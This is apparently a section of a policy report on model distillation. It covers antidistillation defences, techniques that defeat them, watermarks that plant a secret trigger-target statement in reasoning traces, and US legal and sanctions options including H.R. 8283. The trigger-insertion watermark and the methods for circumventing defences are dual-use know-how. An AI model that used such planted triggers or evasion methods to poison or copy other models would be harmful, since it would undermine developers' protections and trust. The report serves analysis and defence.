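Ma and colleagues left the teacher model unchanged and had a second model rewrite its reasoning before anyone saw it. The rewriter had to keep the answer correct and the text coherent while making the reasoning bad to learn from. Another model proposed instructions for the rewriter, and the researchers kept those that hurt the performance of several stand-in students most. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a reduction of up to 61.3%, and stronger students' scores fell more than weaker ones'.

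The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. This improvement probably depends on the choice of models, since the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has about 17 times as many weights as the teacher. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct it, and would have to pay for a second one to process every answer.

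*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a gentler form of rewriting, which removes the model's remarks to itself and puts each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning for it. Ma and colleagues judge that this method preserves the meaning better but protects less against distillation.

*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a defence for the case where an interface also returns the model's probabilities, as some do. It starts from a quantity in information theory, the conditional mutual information $I(X; Z \mid Y)$, where $X$ is the text so far, $Z$ the teacher's raw scores and $Y$ the correct next token. This measures how much the scores reveal about the text beyond what the correct token reveals. If the teacher put all its probability on "cup", the quantity would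 be zero, and matching the teacher's probabilities would teach the student no more than the word itself.

Their defence multiplies the scores by a matrix, which they train with this loss:

$$L_M = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\langle g, g'\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g'\|}$$

Here $g$ is the direction in which the original scores would push a stand-in's weights during training, and $g'$ is the direction for the altered scores. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. It started at 1, when the directions agreed, and fell to about −0.2 in training, an angle of just over 100 degrees, so the altered scores then pushed the student slightly against the original direction.

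Fang and colleagues prove that applying a matrix can never increase the mutual information. But an invertible matrix doesn't reduce it either, and a matrix built like theirs is normally invertible. The protection therefore probably comes from misleading the student rather than removing information.

On 500 MATH problems, the defence lowered a Qwen teacher's accuracy from 53.8% to 50.4% and the accuracy of a student with 3 billion weights from 50.8% to 44.0%. However, the same student scored 49.4% when trained only on the correct solutions, without the teacher. A developer who noticed the damage could switch to this method and lose only 1.4 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the students usually lost one to four points.

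The newest method, from November 2026, changes the teacher's style. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, record a Gemma model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, first when it answers normally and then when it answers in a disruptive style. The average difference gives a direction $\hat v$, which they add to the activations $x$ as the model writes:

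$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,\hat{v}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect, and multiplying by the size of $x$ keeps it steady through a long answer. The model switches among four styles: informal notes, dense jargon, a digression on another subject, and a false start that it then corrects. GSM8K scores fell by roughly 9 to 11% for three of the four students and by 6 to 7% for the strongest, Qwen3-8B. Using only the digression style lowered one student's score by up to 32%.

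The style changes take much less time than the methods that use a stand-in. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's tests, 20 problems took 200 seconds without a defence, 236 with the style changes, 719 with antidistillation sampling and 1,107 with DOGe, which made the answers very long. About 19% of the answers from antidistillation sampling had no final answer, against 1% with the style changes.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay would alter answers only for customers whom the provider has flagged as malicious. The burden on honest users therefore depends on the detector, which the two assume exists and do not build. An honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, as with Fable 5's original hidden safeguard. The detector also has to catch most of the copying. Student models did clearly worse only when at least 75% of their training answers were altered, and when half or fewer were,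 they did about as well as with no defence. If a laboratory buys other people's conversations from a reseller, many of its answers will come from accounts that the provider had no reason to flag.

### Nine simpler defences

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang tested nine configurations of defences that any provider could add without changing the model: three strengths of paraphrasing, three rates of deliberately wrong answers, removal of the working, and two limits on length. The teacher was always Qwen3-14B, and the student was a Qwen model half its size. Jiang tested the students on competition mathematics, Python programming and conversation. Another model scored the conversation out of ten.

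| Defence | Student's mathematics | Student's programming | Student's conversation | Average loss to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrasing | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrasing | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
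| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| At most 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| At most 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Most of the differences are small enough to be chance. The apparent improvement in programming from 91.5% to 93.9% is a difference of four problems out of 164. Wrong answers do seem to make the student gradually worse at conversation, but they harm the teacher more than the student. At the 30% rate, the teacher's mathematics score fell by almost a quarter, while the student's fell by 1.2 points.

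Only removing the working made a large difference, and it hurt users even more than it hurt the copier. The teacher's mathematics score dropped from 78.4% to 12.6%. Hiding the working shouldn't change an answer the teacher has already reached, so the procedure may often have damaged the answer as well. If so, the student's 31.4% reflects bad answers in its training data as well as missing working, and the working matters less to a copier than that score suggests.

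### Copiers who do more than collect answers

Jiang's copier asked each question once and trained on whatever answer it got. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that the copiers in nearly all the other experiments did the same. They argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without specifying what the copier can do, and they propose stating how many requests it can make, how many different questions it has, and which features the API offers.

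To show why this matters, they repeated the test of antidistillation sampling with the original models and 5,231 questions from GSM8K. They used five strengths of the defence, all of which left the teacher at least 70% accurate. Under the original test method, a defence that lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20% lowered the student's by about 40%. Routine cleaning of the collected text, which needs no extra requests, recovered much of that loss and raised the student above its original accuracy at every strength. When the copier could make twice as many requests as it had questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest strengths.

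It's reasonable to allow the copier those extra requests because the defence gives honest users a reason to repeat theirs. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user needs about 1.4 attempts on average to get a correct answer. A provider that sells worse answers can hardly forbid users to ask again. When Libon and colleagues gave the copier as many attempts as an honest user would need, the student recovered nearly all its accuracy at the stronger settings too.

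A company could weaken a defence without realising it by adding a convenient feature to its API. Some providers, for example, let customers write the opening of the model's answer, and with that feature the defence failed almost completely at all five strengths. Anthropic has removed the feature from Claude, beginning with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The early tests also stop when the student has finished imitating the teacher, whereas a real developer would go on to reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, added that stage in September. They trained a Qwen student with half a billion weights on answers from antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three strengths hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students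 from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with one trained on normal answers, and these three students all did better than one that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and no company could sell a model that had lost 86% of its performance.

Reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success to build on. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time after ordinary distillation. In 64 independent attempts, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, and training can then reinforce whatever worked. If a defence reduces the success rate to 2%, that chance is still 73%. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation mainly widens the range of problems a student can sometimes solve, and that reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably.

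They also tested a defence that companies already use, which is to show customers a summary instead of the model's hidden reasoning. A Llama student model with 3 billion weights was trained on material based on the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, it was about as good at mathematics as a student trained on the full hidden reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw the results and agreed to their publication.

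Javaheri and colleagues conclude that altering single answers is unlikely to stop distillation, because an answer that lets a researcher follow a proof also lets a student model learn it. They would prefer that companies detect suspicious groups of requests while a campaign is running. Their evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check each attempt. A defence might last longer in subjects such as legal advice, where the developer needs a capable grader to tell good attempts from bad ones.

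They make an exception for refusing to answer any questions on a dangerous subject. By their account, Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5's refusal to answer hacking questions had foiled a rival developer's attempt to improve its own model's hacking ability. Such a refusal protects the skill from being copied by withholding it from everyone, including honest security researchers.

### From a small student to a large developer

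Few of these students had more than 8 billion weights. The largest, in the test of gentler rewriting, had 32 billion, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The results also conflict on whether the defences work better or worse as students improve. Ma's stronger students lost more, while Ngo and Chattopadhyay's strongest lost less.

A large developer already filters its training data, so it would throw out much of the nonsense and many of the unfinished answers. It could also paraphrase the answers it kept. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that an older paraphrasing program couldn't undo their changes of style, but a capable language model with 14 billion weights could. Some of the rewritten answers then taught students better than the originals. Ma and colleagues report that their defence survived paraphrasing, but they also used an older program.

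Ma and colleagues also assume that the copier has only one teacher, but a large developer can mix several teachers with data of its own. If Claude's answers made up a fifth of a data set, altering every one of them would leave four fifths of the data unchanged. The style changes failed when only half the answers were altered, so altering a fifth would probably protect very little. A developer could also train trial models with and without each source, discover that Claude's answers made its models worse, and leave them out.

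The experiments also don't cover every way of using a teacher. The defences they test alter long answers that a student imitates, so they offer little protection against a developer who asks Claude only for a grade or whether an example is worth keeping. The experiments also concentrate on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, whereas Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted agentic work. In Jiang's tests, programming ability survived all nine defences.

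Even so, a defence that doesn't ruin the student may make copying more expensive, because the developer has to check more answers, repeat more requests and pay for rewriting. Outsiders don't know how much companies already rely on such defences. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Anthropic's programming agent showed the API silently inserting invented tool definitions into some sessions. That might confuse a student trained on records of those sessions, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect.

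### Marks that could prove copying afterwards

A provider that can't stop distillation may still be able to prove that it happened, using a watermark hidden in its answers. One kind makes the model slightly favour a secret set of tokens. If the set makes up half of ordinary text and 60% of the model's, 1,000 tokens from the model would include about 600 from the set instead of 500, which is more than six standard deviations above chance.

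A student that learned only partly from marked answers would show a weaker pattern. If 51% of its tokens came from the secret set, 1,000 tokens would be too few to show this, and the provider would need about 62,500 to reach five standard deviations. Investigators can easily generate that much text from an open-weight model. The test is fair only if the secret set is random enough that a model that never learned from the marked answers wouldn't favour the same tokens.

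Ma and colleagues use a different kind of mark. They invent a secret trigger and target, and have the rewriter insert a statement linking the two into 10% of the reasoning traces. Later they question the suspect model about the trigger. A model that trained on the traces tends to respond with the target, while one that didn't should not. They compared this with four earlier methods on GSM8K. The table gives detection rates, then false alarms, after 20 questions to each student.

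| Mark | Teacher's accuracy | Llama, 8 billion weights | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 88.8% | – | – | – |
| Replaced synonyms (2022) | 88.8% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| Hidden wave in the probabilities (2023) | 69.0% | 6% / 16% | 4% / 13% | 8% / 7% |
| Favoured tokens (2023) | 71.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 88% / 0% |
| Inserted messages (2025) | 88.8% | 100% / 2% | 52% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
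| Secret pair in rewritten traces (2026) | 91.0% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The synonym test flags every model, so it's useless as evidence. The favoured tokens rarely produced a false alarm, but they usually didn't survive distillation. The two recent methods did much better, and the secret pair needed fewer questions than the inserted messages. With only five questions, the secret pair identified the larger Llama student every time, compared with 77% for the inserted messages.

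These false-alarm rates are encouraging but may not be low enough to support a public accusation. Each comes from 100 trials on a single innocent model, and even zero false alarms in 100 trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. An investigator who tested 50 innocent models with a 2% false-alarm rate would falsely accuse one on average. More questions, several independent pairs and tests on many models known to be innocent would strengthen the evidence.

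The mark must also survive the developer's later work. Ma and colleagues tried three ways of removing theirs. It remained detectable after each, and the student's accuracy fell. But they didn't try the kind of capable rewriting model that undid the style changes, and they tested their students right after fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning that a real developer would add. They put the mark in visible reasoning traces, so a company that hides its traces would have to put it in the summaries or answers instead.

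Investigators can't use watermarks to settle old disputes unless the answers carried them at the time. Anthropic's disclosed watermark was introduced with Fable 5.1, which came out after Kimi K3. Unless earlier models had an undisclosed watermark, investigators must rely on weaker signs of origin, such as a model calling itself ChatGPT.

A provider could help rule out accidental copying from the public web by giving each suspected network of accounts its own secret pair. If one of the pairs later turned up in a Chinese model, the provider would know which network's answers had reached the developer, but not whether the developer had collected them itself or bought them from a reseller.

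## The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the use of sanctions

If a watermark proved that a Chinese model had been trained on Claude's answers, Anthropic would still need to show that the copying broke a law and find a court that could enforce that law against people in Beijing. American law offers little help with either. Under H.R. 8283, a bill in Congress, the government would instead identify the copiers and could then restrict their trade with the United States.

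### What existing law offers

American officials often call distillation theft of intellectual property, but Sokhansanj finds that the usual intellectual property protections cover it poorly. Copyright can protect a model's software code, which a distiller never sees. It doesn't normally protect the model's answers, because an AI system can't be an author under American law. If a person contributes enough to an answer to hold the copyright, that person is more likely to be the customer than someone at Anthropic. A student model can learn from a teacher model's text without using any patented method, and the American companies haven't alleged that distillers infringed their patents.

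Trade secret law comes closer, but it protects only information that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from Claude. Anthropic could argue that millions of answers together reveal something no ordinary customer could learn. In Compulife v. Newman, a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over life insurance quotes that a competitor had collected in bulk from a website, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Sokhansanj regards that case as the outer limit of the argument, because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code.

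He wrote in July 2026 that the position would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, but that he saw no evidence they had. Since then, Panfilov and colleagues have shown that obtaining it was possible, and Anthropic has said that distillers commonly exploited a weakness of this kind. Encrypted reasoning is a much better candidate for a trade secret than an answer that every customer can read.

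The clearest legal violation by distillers is breach of contract. If a customer violates the terms of service, the provider can close the account and sue for its losses. But Anthropic would have trouble proving how much it had lost, since nobody knows how much distillation helped its competitors. If a transfer station opened the accounts, the developer that distilled the model may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. Even if Anthropic won in an American court, the ruling would have little effect on a company that keeps its money in China.

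The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed their authorised access. In Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court decided in 2021 that people who are allowed to access information don't break this law just by doing so for an improper purpose. A customer who trains a model on answers from a valid account has therefore probably broken only a contract. In United States v. Cuomo, however, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

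A distiller who returns under a false name after a ban looks more like the defendants in Cuomo. A court might still distinguish the two cases, because the distiller receives answers to its own questions rather than somebody else's records. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that the hacking law may fit distillation better than trade secret charges, but says that an indictment would be hard to enforce against anyone in China.

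### What would count as an attack

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on April 15, 2026, with John Moolenaar as co-sponsor. As introduced, the bill relies on export controls and sanctions, which the government can impose without bringing anyone to court. It doesn't make distillation a crime or give AI companies a new right to sue.

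The central term is "model extraction attack". It means extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorisation in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The queries must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- They get round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- They use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
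- They break terms of service that specifically forbid using outputs to train or improve another model.

A closed-source model is one whose American owner keeps the weights private and sets the terms of access. Training on the outputs of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the security agencies listed among Moonshot's teacher models, would therefore not be an attack, because OpenAI published the model's weights. Training that follows the provider's terms would not be an attack either.

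Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing, their focus on particular abilities, coordination among accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same evidence in February, and officials would have to rule out the same innocent explanations.

The bill applies only to foreigners. It covers anyone based in China or Russia, or controlled from there, and the government could add other countries that are under an American arms embargo. It also covers any other foreign person or company that carries out an attack. The bill would cover a French company that distilled OpenAI's models in breach of contract, but not xAI, which Musk says did distil them.

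The definition of a model extraction attack has no minimum size. Suppose a Canadian student uses an account in her own name to collect 200 answers and fine-tunes a small model on them. If the provider's terms forbid all training on outputs, she has carried out a model extraction attack. Officials are unlikely to pursue her, but the definition does not distinguish her 200 answers from MiniMax's 13 million exchanges.

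The definition may also miss a serious case, in which a laboratory buys recorded conversations from a reseller. The definition depends on how somebody queried the model, but the laboratory made no queries, and the programmers who did weren't trying to train a model. The government could argue that the laboratory extracted the model's capabilities indirectly, but the wording doesn't clearly support this.

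The bill covers many resellers as "fraudulent account network providers". These are foreign entities that knowingly provide accounts to people in China or another country of concern when the model's owner excludes those people because of their location. A transfer station would qualify even if its customers used the accounts only for ordinary tasks such as homework, not for distillation. The bill exempts services that only disguise a user's location to give people access to the internet for free expression. An American who sold the same accounts would not be covered by the definition.

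### The assessment, the list and the penalties

The Secretary of State would have 180 days to establish which foreign entities had carried out attacks or run account networks, working with the agencies that oversee export policy. The assessment would also have to cover:

- the countries involved, and any help from their governments;
- the attackers' methods, and how many attacks they attempted in the previous two calendar years;
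- the strengths and weaknesses of ways to detect attacks;
- the economic and security consequences of successful attacks;
- a plan for working with allies.

Congress would receive a report 30 days later and updates for three years. The report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. The bill would also set up a confidential channel for companies to share information with the government.

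According to Just Security, the assessment is valuable because the public debate has so far relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were distilled. Just Security expects it to show how much each Chinese laboratory depends on distillation. That may be optimistic, because measuring this dependence would require a controlled experiment, which secret intelligence cannot replace.

The State Department would publish the names of attackers in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years. It could not reveal an AI company's confidential information without permission. The bill sets no standard of proof for the list and no procedure for an accused company to see the evidence or get its name removed.

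The list would cover attacks "in the past year", which could exclude much of what the security agencies alleged in September. If the bill became law on the last day of 2026, the assessment would be due on June 29, 2027, and the list would reach back to about the end of June 2026. The agencies dated DeepSeek's distillation to no later than mid-2025 and MiniMax's to late 2025. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators ended on June 5, 2026. Based on those dates, only Moonshot and perhaps Z.ai would qualify, unless the assessment found newer activity by the others.

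The first possible penalty is being added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The committee of agencies that controls the list would have to vote within 210 days on whether to add the attackers, the account networks that helped them, and affiliates with at least 50% common ownership, but it could vote against adding them.

The literal wording makes this vote compulsory only for attacks that occur after the initial assessment, so a developer that stopped the day before would escape it. Congress may have intended the assessment as a warning, but the vote is due only 30 days later, which leaves little time to discover new attacks. Just Security reads the provision more broadly, as covering everyone the process identifies. The committee can already add a company at any time, so the wording affects only which companies it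 must consider.

The heavier penalty is optional. The President "may" use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions, to block an attacker's property. Americans holding any of that property would then have to freeze it, and all Americans would have to stop dealing with the attacker. A wilful violation of IEEPA carries up to 20 years in prison. The bill exempts food, medicine, humanitarian aid and intelligence work.

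Presidents already have this power if they declare a national emergency, so the bill mainly adds the compulsory assessment, the public list and the vote. These would make it harder for an administration to do nothing without explaining why.

### Progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it on April 22, a week after its introduction. The Lobby's bill tracker entry, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, lists the vote as 43 to 0 and passage by the full House as pending.

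In June, Huizenga tried to attach the whole bill to the annual defence authorisation bill, which attracts other measures because Congress almost always passes it. His version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), made the Commerce Department responsible for the assessment and the public list instead of the State Department. The attempt seems to have failed. In the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments for floor debate, the entry under Huizenga's name concerns missile technology for Australia and the United Kingdom.

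The House passed its defence bill on July 22. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiators had drawn up from the House and Senate versions. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg story, the bill includes three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and Congress was on track to pass them within days.

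H.R. 8283 is not one of the three, though some of its provisions could still be elsewhere in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which has nine divisions, including one called "Other Matters". In early December there was no public sign that negotiators had included it, and it had not become law on its own. If it isn't in the defence bill, it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, unless both chambers pass it separately first.

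In October, members of both parties made a more modest proposal. They wanted NIST, the federal standards institute, to develop guidance against distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

The administration doesn't need H.R. 8283 to act, but it does not appear to have listed or sanctioned any company over distillation. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging it to put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. Z.ai, one of the six developers that the security agencies accused, was already on the list. The Commerce Department had added the company, then known as Zhipu AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military.

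### What each penalty would do to open-weight models

Adding a company to the Entity List restricts what Americans can send it but doesn't restrict what they can get from it. If the Commerce Department listed Moonshot, American suppliers would need a licence to send it chips, software or unpublished technical information, and Just Security recommends that the department refuse nearly all applications. Americans could still download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and build products on it. The department's testing centre, CAISI, ran a downloaded copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 while Z.ai was on the list.

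Blocking sanctions would go much further, barring Moonshot from selling access to its models to American customers, renting American servers or taking money from American investors. The American site Hugging Face would probably have to close Moonshot's account. Moonshot could still publish on a Chinese site, and nobody could recall the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

| Activity | If the developer is on the Entity List | If the President blocks its property |
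|---|---|---|
| Sending it American chips or software | Needs a licence, usually refused under Just Security's plan | Forbidden |
| Buying access to its models | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Running a downloaded copy of its weights | Allowed | Uncertain |
| Dealing with companies it owns | Depends on the rules for affiliates | Forbidden if it owns at least half |

The uncertain entry matters to many American businesses. Anysphere, which built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, might argue that it isn't dealing with Moonshot if it only runs its own copy. But it uses the weights under a licence from Moonshot, and the Treasury Department, which enforces such sanctions, could decide that Moonshot has a continuing interest in that licence. A cloud provider that shares revenue with Moonshot would have a much weaker argument than one that only hosts the published file.

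IEEPA also exempts "information or informational materials" from some of the president's powers. In 2020, courts relied partly on that exemption when they stopped President Trump from banning TikTok. American users of Chinese models could argue that published weights are information too. The Treasury could avoid the dispute by issuing a general licence, which allows everyone to carry out a certain kind of transaction, such as running weights published before the sanctions began.

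Z.ai's experience suggests that an Entity List entry alone has limited effect. Since its listing, Z.ai has released GLM-5.2, received a high valuation from investors and, according to the security agencies, distilled American models. This is imperfect evidence, because the Commerce Department had listed Z.ai for military work, so giving up distillation wouldn't have got it off the list. Its models might also have been better if it could have bought American chips freely.

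Just Security acknowledges that companies can get around a listing in several ways. Chinese companies have rented American chips through intermediaries and carried data abroad to train models in Southeast Asian data centres. A November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is a related control. Some listed companies have also set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. The Commerce Department wrote a rule that would automatically restrict subsidiaries at least 50% owned by listed companies, then suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

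A listing would also take away less than it seems to, because it would override the January policy on H200 chips, which had led to no sales by late April.

### The case for raising the pressure in steps

Just Security argues that American companies' own defences can't solve the problem, because a developer that gets caught loses only its accounts, and opens new ones within hours. Deterrence requires a larger penalty. In an invented example, a campaign is worth $100 million to a developer and costs $5 million to run. If the developer sees a one in ten chance of punishment, the punishment would have to cost it more than $950 million to make the campaign unprofitable on average. If the chance rises to one in two, anything over $190 million would be enough. Better detection therefore makes a moderate penalty more effective.

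Just Security proposes three phases:

1. The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. An exception would allow discussions about AI safety to continue.
2. The President would declare an emergency under IEEPA over the copying of American models. American cloud companies could no longer provide the listed developers with computing power for training. The government could also block the property of people who ran the campaigns and of the proxy services that supplied the accounts. Other lists could restrict the developers' access to American investors and military contracts.
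3. If the developers still didn't stop, the President would block their property entirely. Foreign cloud companies that kept supplying them would risk sanctions of their own.

At each phase, the government would tell the developers how to get the pressure lifted, for example by making verifiable commitments to stop distilling and to dismantle their account networks. A developer that already faces the maximum penalty has little reason to change, so Just Security would hold back the heaviest sanctions. It approves of the word "may" in H.R. 8283 for the same reason.

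The plan is weakest on verification. A fall in the traffic that Anthropic detects could mean that Moonshot had stopped, found a better reseller or started buying recorded conversations. Inspectors could examine Moonshot's training data, but a Chinese company is unlikely to show it to the American government. A promise to lift the first penalty also depends on every agency's consent, because the committee that runs the Entity List can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it.

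Just Security's second phase would at least reach proxy operators outside China, who may have more to lose from American sanctions than DeepSeek does. A reseller in Singapore needs banks, servers and payment services that deal with the United States. Sanctions on a few large operators could raise the price of access even if they didn't change any laboratory's policy, though smaller operators would probably replace some of them.

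### Property in answers, and the power of a contract

Sokhansanj accepts sanctions as one possible tool but doubts they would stop distillation. He thinks they may work better as punishment or as an instrument of foreign policy. He objects more strongly to treating a model's answers as its developer's property. Developers trained their own models on other people's writing, published research and users' conversations. If they could also forbid others to learn from their models, a few companies with vast amounts of computing power and data would become harder to challenge.

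Sokhansanj also expects a broad definition of theft to spread beyond foreign espionage. If Congress classed distillation as theft of trade secrets in laws against such espionage, American companies could use that definition to sue each other. A small American developer might then be sued for fine-tuning a model on the answers of a competitor's model, even though Congress had only China in mind. He wants the government to pursue false accounts and evasion of bans instead.

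H.R. 8283 largely avoids this danger, because it creates no private claims and doesn't apply to Americans. But its third condition depends on a private contract, so if OpenAI changes its terms to forbid a new kind of training, it also changes which foreign companies the American government can sanction. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports this concern in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, along with a proposal to address it by requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities.

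That narrower definition would lose little. It would probably still cover the Chinese developers, because the security agencies accuse them of disguising their access. It would exclude the Canadian student and a foreign company that openly bought access and then broke its contract. The provider would know to sue that company, which would often be in a country whose courts would hear the claim.

何 also reports worries that the public list would depend too heavily on AI companies' disclosures, and a proposal that the government publish a summary of the evidence for each name. The September advisory supports the proposal, because outsiders could find its errors about DeepSeek's teacher models only because it gave names and dates. A bare list of companies would have been much harder to check.

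Supporters such as FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a hawkish foreign policy, think these drawbacks matter less than the chance to close what the group calls a loophole in the chip controls. The bill would at least create consequences for conduct that now has almost none.

Just Security reports that industry groups have warned about the cost of complying with H.R. 8283, and it considers their concerns legitimate. An American cloud provider would have to check whether each customer was a listed developer, one of its affiliates or a new subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Under blocking sanctions, it would also have to examine payments, hosting agreements and model licences, and even an accidental violation can bring a civil penalty. Large providers already do such checks for other sanctions, but a small company that offers fifty open-weight models may find it easier to drop every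 Chinese one. Just Security recommends general licences and time to wind down existing contracts.

### China's threatened countermeasures

The Chinese government objected to the new American restrictions before Congress had passed any of them. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July, when lawmakers planned to add the three chip measures to the defence bill, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang said that China firmly rejected "inserting negative content about China into the draft legislation". China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures later that month, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and again in September, after the security agencies' advisory.

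China can't do much to the American AI companies directly, because they sell very little there. Just Security expects Beijing to restrict exports of critical minerals instead, as it has done before. The United States can separate hardly any heavy rare earths itself and has only a small buffer against a long interruption in supply.

Retaliation would therefore harm different companies from the ones that the sanctions protect. Heavy rare earths go into the magnets in electric motors and guided weapons, so a car factory in Michigan could run short of parts because of a dispute over the distillation of Claude. Just Security proposes limiting the risk by tying each penalty to documented conduct, stating how sanctioned developers could get it lifted, and preparing for retaliation. It is hard to predict whether Beijing would retaliate over three AI companies, but the risk gives the President a reason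 to start with the Entity List, which would do less immediate damage to both economies.

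## The Frontier Model Forum and what competitors may tell one another

American AI companies can act against distillers without waiting for Congress or the President. They can compare records to recognise a campaign split across several providers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have started to exchange information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but their lawyers worry that a court could treat the cooperation as collusion.

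### What the members exchange

The three companies founded the Forum with Microsoft in 2023 as a non-profit organisation for work on the safety and security of frontier models. Amazon and Meta are now members too. In March 2025 the members agreed to exchange three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is responsible and how they do it;
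- dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

Distillation through fraudulent accounts fits the description of a threat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures. It describes the exchanges only in general terms and doesn't mention distillation.

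The Forum published a brief on distillation on February 23, the day of Anthropic's disclosure. It describes a method that is not among the four CNAS lists. A developer gives the same requests to the teacher and student models, trains a separate program to tell their answers apart, and then rewards the student when the program classifies its answers as the teacher's.

On April 6, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, gave a consistent account to a House subcommittee in June. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes him as saying that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation,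 and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". If the members only help one another recognise distillers, each can still ban the accounts it finds, but they can't plan a joint response.

The Forum's membership also leaves out xAI, start-ups and routing services. CNAS wants the Forum to admit xAI and let services such as OpenRouter take part in its work on distillation. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

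### Why talking to a rival is risky

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain competition. A court may infer such an agreement if rivals exchange information privately and then behave alike, even if they signed nothing.

Suppose Anthropic tells Google and OpenAI that a software company in Singapore seems to be distilling Claude, and within a week all three close its accounts. This stops a distiller if Anthropic was right, but if it was wrong, an honest business has lost access to the best models on the market, and its lawyers may find messages in which its suppliers discussed it. Those messages will look worse if the business was developing a competing model.

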